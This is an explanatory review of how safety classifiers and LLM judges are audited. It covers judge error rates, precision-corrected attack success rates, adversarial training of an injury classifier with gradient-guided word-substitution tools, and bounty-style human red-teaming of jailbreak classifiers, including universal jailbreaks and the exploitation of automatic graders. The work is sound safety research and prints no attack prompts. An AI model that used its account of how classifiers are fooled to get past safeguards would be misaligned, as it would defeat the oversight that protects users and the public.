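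*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) compared models on five sets of labelled user prompts using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for harmful prompts. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.815, and a specialised safety model with only 4 billion parameters averaged 0.809. The choice of dataset made a bigger difference. GPT-5.4 scored 0.920 on a dataset that tests for excessive caution and 0.676 on one made up of real conversations with chatbots.

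The strongest result for a recent frontier model comes from *Blind Men and the Elephant*, where GPT-5.6 Sol judged answers on a factual task. It ranked the four models in the same order as people did and overstated their rates of complete recall by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The overstatement was 2.0 points for its own answers and 0.9 to 1.5 points for those of the other three models, a difference too small to show that it favours its own answers. None of these studies tested a frontier model from late 2026 on harmful-looking answers that another judge had already flagged, the kind on which the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* failed.

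### Harm that judges miss

*A Coin Flip for Safety* could find only StrongREJECT's false positives, because its human reviewers saw only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. Two other studies from 2026 looked for both false positives and false negatives.

Ferrao and colleagues had six students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a large dataset for training safety classifiers. The students agreed with 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for prompts written to disguise their purpose (18.7%) than for ordinary ones (7.0%).

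The researchers chose only borderline prompts, to which a group of three classifiers had assigned a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so these figures don't mean that more than a quarter of WildGuardMix is wrong. The students also often disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.55. If both labels were about equally common, two students agreed on roughly 78% of the prompts, not much more than the 72.5% agreement with the original labels. The new labels seem somewhat better, since a classifier trained with them reached an average F1 of 0.811 on held-out data, compared with 0.800 for the same prompts with the old labels.

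The mistakes were far more one-sided in the GitHub study. Rahman and colleagues had Ministral, a small open model, label 124,757 discussions on the programming platform as toxic or non-toxic. A second program picked out 1,874 that Ministral had probably mislabeled, and two of the researchers reviewed them in about 16 hours. They changed 169 labels, 155 from non-toxic to toxic and 14 from toxic to non-toxic.

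Ministral had labelled more than 99% of conversations non-toxic, so there were few toxic labels to overturn. The reviewers also saw its label and explanation, which may have made them less willing to overrule it. Still, 155 is large compared with the 805 conversations Ministral called toxic.

Unlike most such studies, this one also checked a sample of the conversations that nobody had picked out for review. Of 4,800 that Ministral had labelled non-toxic, 4 were toxic. Scaled up to the whole collection, that is about 100 more missed conversations (95% interval roughly 30 to 260). Adding these to the 155 suggests that Ministral missed about a quarter of the toxic conversations, even though about 99.8% of its labels were correct. Of 200 unreviewed conversations that it had labelled toxic, 7 were harmless.

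Whether a judge flags too much or too little thus depends heavily on the material. If the paper's counts are right, StrongREJECT flagged far too many answers to harmful requests. Ministral flagged too little in conversations where toxicity is rare and often takes the form of condescension or dismissiveness.

### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to use several judges and take a majority vote. This works if the judges make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether unanimous judges are more likely to be right, using a concordance score:

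$$S=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful. With four judges, S is 1 if they are unanimous, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. The researchers averaged S over the answers to each of 100 harmful requests and found no reliable link with accuracy. For several requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with people. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either.

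The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on answers that other judges had got wrong. Accuracy was between 34% and 45% when exactly one of the other judges was right, and as low as 17% when none was. The researchers take this as a sign that the judges fail on the same difficult answers.

A shared tendency to flag too much would, however, explain part of the drop. Suppose that four judges each flag 80% of harmful answers and 70% of harmless ones, with otherwise independent errors. Each is right 55% of the time on a balanced set. When three are wrong, the answer is almost certainly harmless, and the fourth is right only about 31% of the time. Stricter thresholds would help with this, but not if all the judges misread the same answers. The low AUROC for JailJudge suggests that thresholds alone were not the problem, at least for that judge.

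The researchers propose restricting evaluations to requests that judges handle well. On the best 41 requests, average accuracy was 70%, up from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. The researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, so the 70% is probably too high. Results from the restricted evaluation also can't be extended to the excluded requests, which may include those where harm is hardest to recognise.

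Results from other tasks are no more encouraging. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged replies to users with signs of psychosis. Gemini's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75, Qwen's was 0.68 and Kimi's was 0.56. The majority vote scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone, though a vote can still be useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best. The jury's kappa varied from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria, a much larger gap than the one between the jury and any single model.

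Rahman and colleagues tried using a second model, Qwen, to find Ministral's mistakes. Ministral made 78 errors on the 898 conversations with human labels. Qwen disagreed with it on 87 conversations, but Ministral was wrong in only 4 of these. On the other 74 errors, Qwen gave the same wrong label as Ministral.

The small program that later picked out the 1,874 conversations worked much better. The researchers had trained it on human labels to predict when Ministral would be wrong, using eight scores that Ministral gave each conversation for features such as escalation and subtle criticism. It selected 80 of the 898 conversations, and those 80 included 54 of the 78 errors. It relied mostly on signs of rising tension and hardly at all on open hostility, which Ministral usually recognised by itself.

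### Correcting a success rate for precision

Studies of attacks on language models usually report a success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge flags at least one answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects this rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. For example, a success rate of 60% and a precision of 25% give a corrected rate of 15%.

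The correction can reverse a comparison. In one of the paper's examples, the attack with the highest success rate before the correction had the lowest after it. This attack makes thousands of attempts per request, so it has many chances to produce a harmless answer that the judge flags by mistake. The researchers also found that human ratings of harm did not rise consistently as the attacks went on.

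They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If every flagged answer had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five of them would include at least one harmful answer 71% of the time, and ten would 92% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent. The judges were much less accurate for some requests than for others, so they may have wrongly flagged all ten answers to the same request for the same reason.

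Multiplying by precision removes false positives but doesn't add the harmful answers that the judge missed. Let a be the share of requests with a flagged answer, π the share of those in which the model really gave a harmful answer, and m the share of the remaining requests for which it gave one that the judge missed. The true success rate is then

$$a\,\pi+(1-a)\,m$$

and the corrected rate contains only the first term. Suppose that one attack has a = 60%, π = 25% and m = 5%, while another has a = 20%, π = 80% and m = 25%, because it leads to answers in a style that the judge doesn't recognise. Their corrected rates are nearly equal, at 15% and 16%, but their true rates are 17% and 36%.

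To estimate m, people have to label some of the answers that the judge passed, as Rahman and colleagues did with their 5,000 unreviewed conversations. Precision also has to be measured on the same model and attack, because it changes with the base rate of harm.

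## What can human adversaries with software tools find that sampling misses?

Auditors can estimate how much harm a classifier misses by rating a sample of the outputs it passed, but only if misses are common enough to turn up in the sample. When misses are very rare, auditors can ask people to search for them. These adversaries, or red-teamers, write or edit texts until they have a harmful one that the classifier scores as safe. They can find failures that even 100,000 random texts don't contain, but their finds don't show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use.

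### High-stakes reliability

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define high-stakes reliability as avoiding even one catastrophic failure while a system is in use. The system also has to do its ordinary job well, since a model that never answers would avoid catastrophes but be of no use. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophic output when they see one, but cannot check every output. For example, a developer might have people check tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the finished system might produce hundreds of millions.

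Random testing has little statistical power at such low failure rates. By the rule of three, auditors need about three million ratings without a single failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million outputs. Comparing systems also takes many ratings. If one system fails 3 times in 100,000 outputs and another fails half as often, auditors would need about 1.6 million rated outputs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stratified sampling helps only if the failures score higher than the other texts the classifier passes.

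Ziegler and colleagues therefore propose two substitute measures, the failure rate on texts that adversaries wrote to cause failures and how hard it is to find a new failure.

### Crowdworkers against an offensive-language classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to get offensive messages past a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. "Offensive" meant anything the workers thought unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points per game, one for each offensive message that was classified as safe, with two tries per point. After every 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained the classifier on them, and workers then had to get messages past both the new version and the original.

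The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In a fourth round, the workers wrote replies within a conversation, and the average rose to 2.89. An innocent sentence can be cruel as a reply, and the classifier had learned to judge sentences on their own. Its resistance to one kind of attack had not fully carried over to another. (The paper also states that 76.8% of messages in the fourth round got past both classifiers. With two tries per point, that would give an average score of about 4.7, so the two figures don't fit together.)

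Between 1% and 3% of the workers' successful messages contained profanity, compared with 18% of the messages they wrote when they had no classifier to beat. On a test set of adversarial messages, a classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages reached an F1 of 41.8, while one trained on the same number of adversarial messages reached 67.6. But the second classifier did worse than the original on Wikipedia comments because, although it found more of the offensive ones, its precision dropped from 85% to 71%.

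In the same year, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues published *Trick Me If You Can*, in which people wrote questions to defeat question-answering systems. The interface showed them a saliency map, which marks the words that most influence a system's output. Ziegler and colleagues adopted this idea and added a tool that suggests replacement words.

### A classifier for injuries in stories

Ziegler and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, deliberately chose a simple failure to treat as a catastrophe. Their system receives three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce a new injury to a person or animal or reveal that an earlier one was worse than it seemed. An injury is anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut, including illness and death.

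A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, generated the continuations. A classifier with 304 million parameters scored each one for injury. The system sampled continuations until one scored below a threshold, up to a limit of 100 tries. A continuation counted as a failure if it contained an injury and the classifier let it through.

The first version of the classifier, the baseline, learned from 166,210 labelled texts, each consisting of a prompt and a continuation. Injuries are rare in random passages, so the team searched for likely ones with word patterns, such as "sliced" near a weapon and without any mention of food. The researchers then collected adversarial texts in three rounds:

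1. Contractors wrote texts by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a text if they believed that it contained an injury and the score was below 5%.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these texts, changing names and details. The team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier still passed.
3. Contractors started from a text with an injury and edited it, with the help of software, until it scored below 5%. These are tool-assisted rewrites.

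The software used the gradient of the classifier's score to highlight the words to which the score was most sensitive. When a contractor clicked on a word, a menu listed plausible replacements from another language model, starting with those that lowered the score most. Contractors could also type their own changes. In one example from the paper, 23 minutes of editing lowered a text's score from 67% to 0.2%, although one manual edit along the way raised it from 0.6% to 7%.

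Other contractors then labelled the texts:

| Round | Texts added to the training data | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

The classifier had passed many of these texts and the labellers agreed that they were harmless, so they were not failures. An audit that counts adversaries' submissions as failures without independent labels would overstate their number.

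The team trained a new classifier after each round, which gave four versions to compare. To keep the amount of training data constant, it removed one ordinary text for every adversarial text it added.

The researchers also tried to train a language model as the adversary. They had no automatic way to check whether a text contained an injury, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The disagreement often came from a false positive by one classifier rather than a miss by the other. The model's texts also became repetitive.

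### What 100,033 random texts could show

To test ordinary performance, the team collected 100,033 new texts without selecting for injuries and had at least two people label each one. They found 2,447 injuries. The final column of the table gives an estimate for the whole system, which redraws continuations until the classifier accepts one:

| Classifier | Injuries missed | Harmless texts rejected | Failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) |
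|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With manual texts | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The test could not rank the classifiers. The 95% interval for the true miss rate is about 0.01% to 0.30% for a classifier that missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, and 0.03% to 0.36% for one that missed 3.

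With so few misses, the comparison also depends on how people read individual sentences. The four classifiers missed four different texts in total. On rereading, the researchers called only one of these clearly injurious, a remark implying that another character had died. The final classifier had caught it. In another text, someone tells a character that he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean that he was ill, injured or drunk.

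#### The weighted failure rate

The share of injuries among the test texts that the classifier accepted can differ from the failure rate of the whole system. The test set has one continuation per prompt, while the system redraws until the classifier accepts one. Prompts with many rejected continuations, such as battle scenes, are therefore rarer among the accepted test texts than among the system's outputs.

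Suppose there are 900 calm prompts and 100 battle scenes. The classifier accepts every continuation of the calm prompts, and none contains an injury. It accepts one in ten continuations of the battle scenes, and one in ten of those accepted contains an injury it missed. A test that samples one continuation per prompt yields 910 accepted texts and one failure, or 0.11%. The real system produces one output for each of the 1,000 prompts, so 100 outputs continue battle scenes and 10 of them contain injuries, a failure rate of 1%.

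Ziegler and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to prompts with a low acceptance rate:

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\hat a_i}$$

The sums run over the accepted texts. For text i, c_i is 1 if people found an injury and 0 otherwise, and â_i is the share the classifier accepts out of 100 fresh continuations of the same prompt. In the invented example, each accepted battle text has a weight of 10. The weights add up to 900 + 100 = 1,000 and the one failure counts as 10, so the estimate is 10/1,000 = 1%, the correct value.

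The intervals in the table are wide because each rests on two or three failures. The team calculated them by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data and recalculating the rate. When there are two failures, roughly one resample in seven contains neither, so the intervals start at zero.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, as the paper acknowledges, because resampling cannot produce a failure that the original sample didn't contain. The weights ranged from 1 to 100 and added up to roughly 100,000, so a single unseen failure with a weight of 100 would have raised the baseline's estimate from 3 to about 100 in 100,000.

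### The effect of a strict threshold

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the random texts contained an injury. The baseline reduced this by a factor of around 800 before any adversarial training. The team achieved this by setting strict thresholds, rejecting any continuation that scored above roughly 0.2%.

The team chose the lowest threshold that barely affected the quality of the stories. In a final check with 5,000 prompts, people preferred filtered continuations over unfiltered ones 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, counting ties as half. A rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality.

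At these thresholds the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless texts, and only around 9% of the texts that the final classifier flagged in the random test contained an injury. Precision this low does little damage in a story generator, which can draw another sentence, but it would be unacceptable in a chatbot that refuses to answer whenever a message is flagged. The result therefore doesn't transfer easily to other systems. Ziegler and colleagues say that much of the reliability came from the thresholds and that other tasks may not allow such thresholds.

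### Minutes per failure

To compare the classifiers under attack, the team had contractors look for new failures over 14 days. Each contractor attacked one classifier per day, in random order and without knowing which one it was. The texts now had to score below the strict threshold, and at least two other contractors had to check that they contained an injury. The researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of confirmed failures. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the software:

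| | Baseline (95% interval) | After all three rounds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to produce a failure in both conditions. Unlike the random test, this measure distinguished the first classifier from the last, because the contractors produced hundreds of failures. Training also fixed old weaknesses without introducing many new ones. Later classifiers caught many of the rewrites that had fooled earlier ones, and the rewrites that fooled the final classifier fooled earlier ones almost as often.

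The tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier. One member of the team had earlier guessed it would make them ten times as fast. The researchers think the benefit would be larger for more severe injuries, where an adversary has to replace many words in several passes, but they didn't measure this.

Deliberate search is far cheaper than random sampling. The team estimated that finding one failure of the baseline at random would take about 30,000 labels and cost $10,000, while a contractor using the tool needed 13 minutes, which cost about $8. Contractors without the tool needed only 20 minutes, so most of the saving comes from searching deliberately rather than from the software.

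#### What the measure depends on

Minutes per failure measures a classifier's performance against a particular group of people. It changes with their skill and motivation, the information they get, and the threshold. These contractors could see the score change as they typed, which outside attackers usually cannot do.

Contractors could rewrite the continuation as well as the prompt, so they could submit sentences that the story generator would almost never produce. This helps find weaknesses that would matter if the inputs or the generator changed, but it also means that an attack time of 26 minutes can't be converted into a number of failures per 100,000 ordinary outputs.

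An average time also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Many contractors found simple tactics and used them repeatedly, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted training data. Once a tactic has worked, producing more failures of the same kind takes little effort. If a single failure is catastrophic, the time to the first failure and the variety of failures matter more than the average time.

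A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare, unless the search is long. If a contractor found failures at a constant average rate of one every 44 minutes, they would find none in an hour about a quarter of the time.

### Borderline and egregious failures

The measure gives a hint of an old injury as much weight as a graphic death. Most of the contractors' texts were closer to the hint. In a typical one, a remark about a messy job implies that someone slit another character's throat the day before. The contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, and the easiest way to do both is to make the injury barely recognisable.

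A misunderstanding with the labelling company also made the classifiers look easier to defeat. People who labelled the test texts could answer only "yes" or "no", without the "unsure" option they had during training, so many ambiguous rewrites were counted as confirmed failures. Labellers disagreed much more often about the adversarial texts than about random ones.

The researchers themselves found clearer failures with the same software. One of them took about an hour to produce a text in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. After the paper came out, another search produced a similarly explicit death in about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% probability of being injurious. The contractors' averages hadn't indicated that such failures could be found, because the contractors used different tactics and weren't looking for the worst cases.

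An example built to defeat one classifier may be easy for another model to catch. When a reader asked GPT-3 to go through the second text step by step, it identified the injury. This doesn't show that GPT-3 is more robust, since nobody had spent 40 minutes searching for a text that GPT-3 would miss.

One researcher rated the severity of ten contractor rewrites per classifier on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which classifier each had defeated, to find out whether training had made the failures milder. The average severity was somewhat lower for the more heavily trained classifiers. The worst of the ten texts against the baseline mentioned the loss of a hand, and the worst against the final classifier implied that a character's father was dead. The comparison did not include the text about the exploding heart. With only ten texts per classifier and one rater, this is weak evidence about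 average severity and almost none about the worst failures.

### What adversarial training achieved

The team had wanted to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. It later wrote that the project had fallen well short of that goal and that its first public account had been too positive. Failures on random samples had not become less common, and egregious failures remained. The team didn't consider this proof that adversarial training cannot work, because it had identified several mistakes in how it had done the training.

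One was the size of the classifier. With an ordinary cutoff of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a validation set as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in most of them. It had therefore learned little about recognising these injuries. Under a strict threshold, training can still help by raising a text's score from 0.1% to 1%, which is enough for the system to reject the text even though the classifier still rates an injury as very unlikely.

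The researchers also suspect that the classifier learned to recognise signs of the attacks rather than injuries. Texts edited word by word often read strangely, and a classifier could learn to flag that strangeness. The time per failure also doubled without the tool, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the same pool of contractors may have used similar tactics in both conditions. More frequent retraining would have been a better test because it would have forced the contractors to find new tactics.

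They also proposed rewarding contractors for the severity of the injury instead of the lowest possible score. An audit has to choose what to reward too, because people paid per failure will look for the easiest failures that count.

### Human red-teaming of classifiers in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests use the same basic approach on chatbots, with larger rewards and far more hours. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes a model answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Finding one is much harder than finding a single bad output, because a classifier may block each question in many forms.

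Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a pair of classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, an estimated 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got past the classifiers on all ten questions. A language model compared each answer with those from a model without safeguards, and an answer with half as much detail counted as a success.

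Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The time estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high. By the rule of three, even with no full success in 4,720 hours, the true rate could be as high as about one per 1,600 hours.

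As in the injury study, people found the weak point in how failure was defined. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful reports mainly exploited the automatic grading, and many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. The result again partly reflects strictness, since this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a later public test of an improved version with far fewer refusals. Over about 3,700 hours, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal method. Anthropic notes that participants got faster feedback from the automatic grader than a real attacker would have, and that the company left the classifiers unchanged during the test, when in practice it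 could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

#### Comparing four systems

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four classifier systems by high-risk failures per query. A high-risk failure is a method that gets a guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 queries |
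|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system had the lowest rate and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But the comparison depends on very few failures, as did the random test of the injury classifiers, and this weakens it. If the final system and the previous generation were equally easy to defeat, the final system would have had at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time. The team also changed the rewards, the instructions and half of the questions between tests, so the adversaries did not face the same task each time.

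In this study, the effort needed to find a failure depends heavily on how effort is defined. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk failure, which took its discoverer 30 hours. Ziegler and colleagues divide total time by the number of failures, which would give 1,736 hours here. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing, but it is a better guide to how much time a successful attacker needs.

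Who takes part can matter more than how long they search. No participant in the paid programme found a universal method against the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. If nobody succeeds in a bounty programme, the system may still have a universal failure, just as the injury classifier could still have egregious failures when the contractors' texts were borderline.

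#### Expert time as a measure

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how long the institute's experts took to break two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one system and more than 7 hours for the other. The first took only 10 minutes because a publicly known method worked. The time needed to break a system can therefore drop suddenly when someone publishes an attack, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

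The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The time this took varied between companies. Developers had invested less in safeguards against harms other than biological misuse, and jailbreaks for those harms often took much less time to find. More recently, the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These times apply to whole systems, including the chatbot's training to refuse, so they don't measure the strength of a classifier alone.

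Some studies measure the effort of an attack in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that the cost of a reliable attack differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. More capable models are not necessarily more expensive to attack. In data from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

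## How much do raters disagree, and how does that change an audit's result?

Audits check a classifier against human ratings, but people often disagree about which texts are harmful. They disagree most about borderline texts, which are common when adversaries try to get past a classifier. The rule auditors use to combine conflicting ratings can change how many flagged outputs count as false positives.

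### Krippendorff's alpha

Like Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but it allows any number of raters:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement between people who rated the same text. D_e is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random among the texts.

Suppose two raters label ten texts. Both call two texts toxic and six harmless, and they disagree about the other two, so D_o, the share of texts they disagree about, is 0.2. Six of their 20 ratings are "toxic" and 14 are "harmless". D_e, the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the 20 differ, is 2 × 6 × 14/(20 × 19), or about 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.44, or about 0.55.

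Now suppose toxicity is rarer. Out of 100 texts, both raters call one toxic and 97 harmless, and they disagree about two. They agree on 98% of the texts, but alpha is only 0.49 because they disagree about two of the three texts that at least one of them called toxic. Alpha depends on how common toxicity is in the sample, so auditors can't directly compare a value from a sample full of high-scoring texts with one from ordinary outputs.

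### Agreement on ordinary and high-risk texts

In the DeepMind study of detoxified models, Welbl and colleagues found an alpha of 0.49 for the standard model's texts and 0.48 for all models together, which they call fair agreement and similar to earlier research. They counted "not sure" as halfway between toxic and harmless and treated "toxic" and "very toxic" as the same answer, so disagreements about severity did not lower alpha.

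Neither figure describes the top-scored outputs separately. Raters would rarely disagree about a description of a Belgian beer, but they might well disagree about a crude joke with the same score. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot in which five people rated each of 800 online comments, 80 from each tenth of Perspective API's scale. Agreement was 90% for scores below 0.1, fell to 65% between 0.7 and 0.8, and rose to 80% above 0.9. A top band that starts at 0.75, like DeepMind's, may therefore mix fairly clear cases with some of the most divisive ones.

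In the injury study, Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each test text. They disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary texts and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Since 2.4% of the ordinary texts contained injuries, 0.39% disagreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.92. For the adversarial texts, alpha would range from about 0.6 if 84% of them contained injuries to about 0.8 if 50% did. People therefore probably disagreed less even about the texts written to fool the classifier than about DeepMind's texts.

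The labellers probably disagreed less because their question was narrower. They only had to decide, under a precise definition, whether a sentence added an injury, and they had to pass a test of ten texts with known answers. But a 0.39% disagreement rate still amounts to 391 disagreements, far more than the two or three injuries each classifier missed.

### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree because of mistakes, unclear instructions, missing context or different views about what is harmful. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors need to know the cause because the remedies differ. Training helps with mistakes and clearer rules help with ambiguity, but neither resolves a difference in values.

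#### Mistakes

Raters don't always agree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A chance of about 15% that any given answer is a random slip would produce this result, if that chance were the same for every answer. Slips are probably more common on hard cases than on clear ones.

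Some raters also misunderstand what they should rate. Oesterling and colleagues looked for this in DICES, a set of chatbot conversations, each rated by more than a hundred people. They listed the topics and behaviours that appeared in each conversation, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". For each rater, they fitted a small set of rules that predicted which conversations the rater would call unsafe, and compared these rules with ones fitted to an expert's labels.

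The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some consistently marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was fine. In the DeepMind study, the same mistake would have led raters to label harmless continuations of vile prompts as toxic. The study's instructions warned against this with an example of a text that insults an invented people and then praises their folk songs, and told raters to label the praise non-toxic.

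The fitted rules are only a rough guide to what raters think. When Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on labels from five language models, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of the labels correctly, but for some models the rules identified fewer than half of the texts labelled unsafe. A rater who marks down a polite reply to a racist would give the same label whether they misread the task or believed that a chatbot should object to racism.

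#### Unclear instructions and missing context

Welbl and colleagues list kinds of text for which their instructions gave no clear answer:

- neutral reporting on war or crime
- quotations of toxic language, including quotations by someone who disagrees with it
- sarcasm and satire
- discriminatory political opinions
- rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis
- slurs that a group has reclaimed, when nobody knows whether the writer belongs to it
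- sexually explicit text, such as an article about sexual health
- text that only half makes sense.

Many of these cases depend on context that a model's output lacks. A reclaimed slur can be friendly or abusive based on who uses it, but a language model has no identity. Welbl and colleagues decided that models shouldn't use such words at all, though they acknowledged that this would be wrong for some applications. Auditors can write such a decision into the raters' instructions, and Welbl and colleagues expected clearer instructions to increase agreement.

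Raters were told to choose "not sure" when in doubt, but they did so only about 1% of the time. Most disagreements were therefore between raters who had each given a definite answer. An audit that sets aside only the "not sure" ratings will miss nearly all of the contested texts.

Oesterling and colleagues found similar gaps in the rules for chatbots. Some raters thought it unsafe for a chatbot to respond to a harmful remark by changing the subject instead of objecting, or by asking a friendly follow-up question. Experts labeled both responses safe, but the instructions didn't settle either case. Clarifying the instructions would require deciding how a chatbot should behave, so it is hard to tell whether raters disagree because the instructions are ambiguous or because their values differ.

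#### Different readings of the same comment

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, asked the raters themselves why they had disagreed. Three people had rated each of almost 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. They first decided whether a comment might be toxic and then answered detailed questions about what it implied, such as whom it concerned. For 47 English comments, the raters reviewed their answers together and classified the disagreements:

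- *Error*: someone had made a mistake.
- *Orthogonal*: the answers differed, but all were correct.
- *Conditional*: the disagreement followed from an earlier one.
- *Subjective*: the raters understood the comment differently but accepted each other's readings.
- *Disjunct*: none of these explanations fitted.

One comment about an earthquake in Turkey mentioned both divine punishment and President Erdoğan's religious politics. One rater described what it implied about Muslim Turks, another about Erdoğan and a third about the government. This was classified as an orthogonal disagreement because the comment had all three implications.

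The raters originally gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

This result is weak evidence of how much raters disagree over whether a text is toxic, because the researchers selected comments for which the raters had already agreed on that. Across the whole test set, Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement similar to alpha, ranged for toxicity from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. Experts rated the English and Dutch comments and students rated the others, but the experts did not agree with each other more than the students did, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee consistent ratings.

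### Who disagrees with whom

Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic. If a rater who isn't LGBTQ+ has a 30% chance of giving a comment that rating, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater has a 41% chance.

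| Trait | Compared with | Odds of calling a comment toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 times |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 times |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 times |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 times |
| Has seen toxic content aimed at others | Has not | 0.78 times |

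Women and men did not differ significantly in their ratings, nor did conservatives and liberals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that people who often see abuse become used to it. If so, experienced raters may call fewer texts toxic than newcomers would, which matters for audits that use professional labellers.

The make-up of the rater pool may affect an average rating less than these ratios suggest. In the example above, increasing the share of LGBTQ+ raters from this survey's 16% to 50% would raise the average from 32% to 36%.

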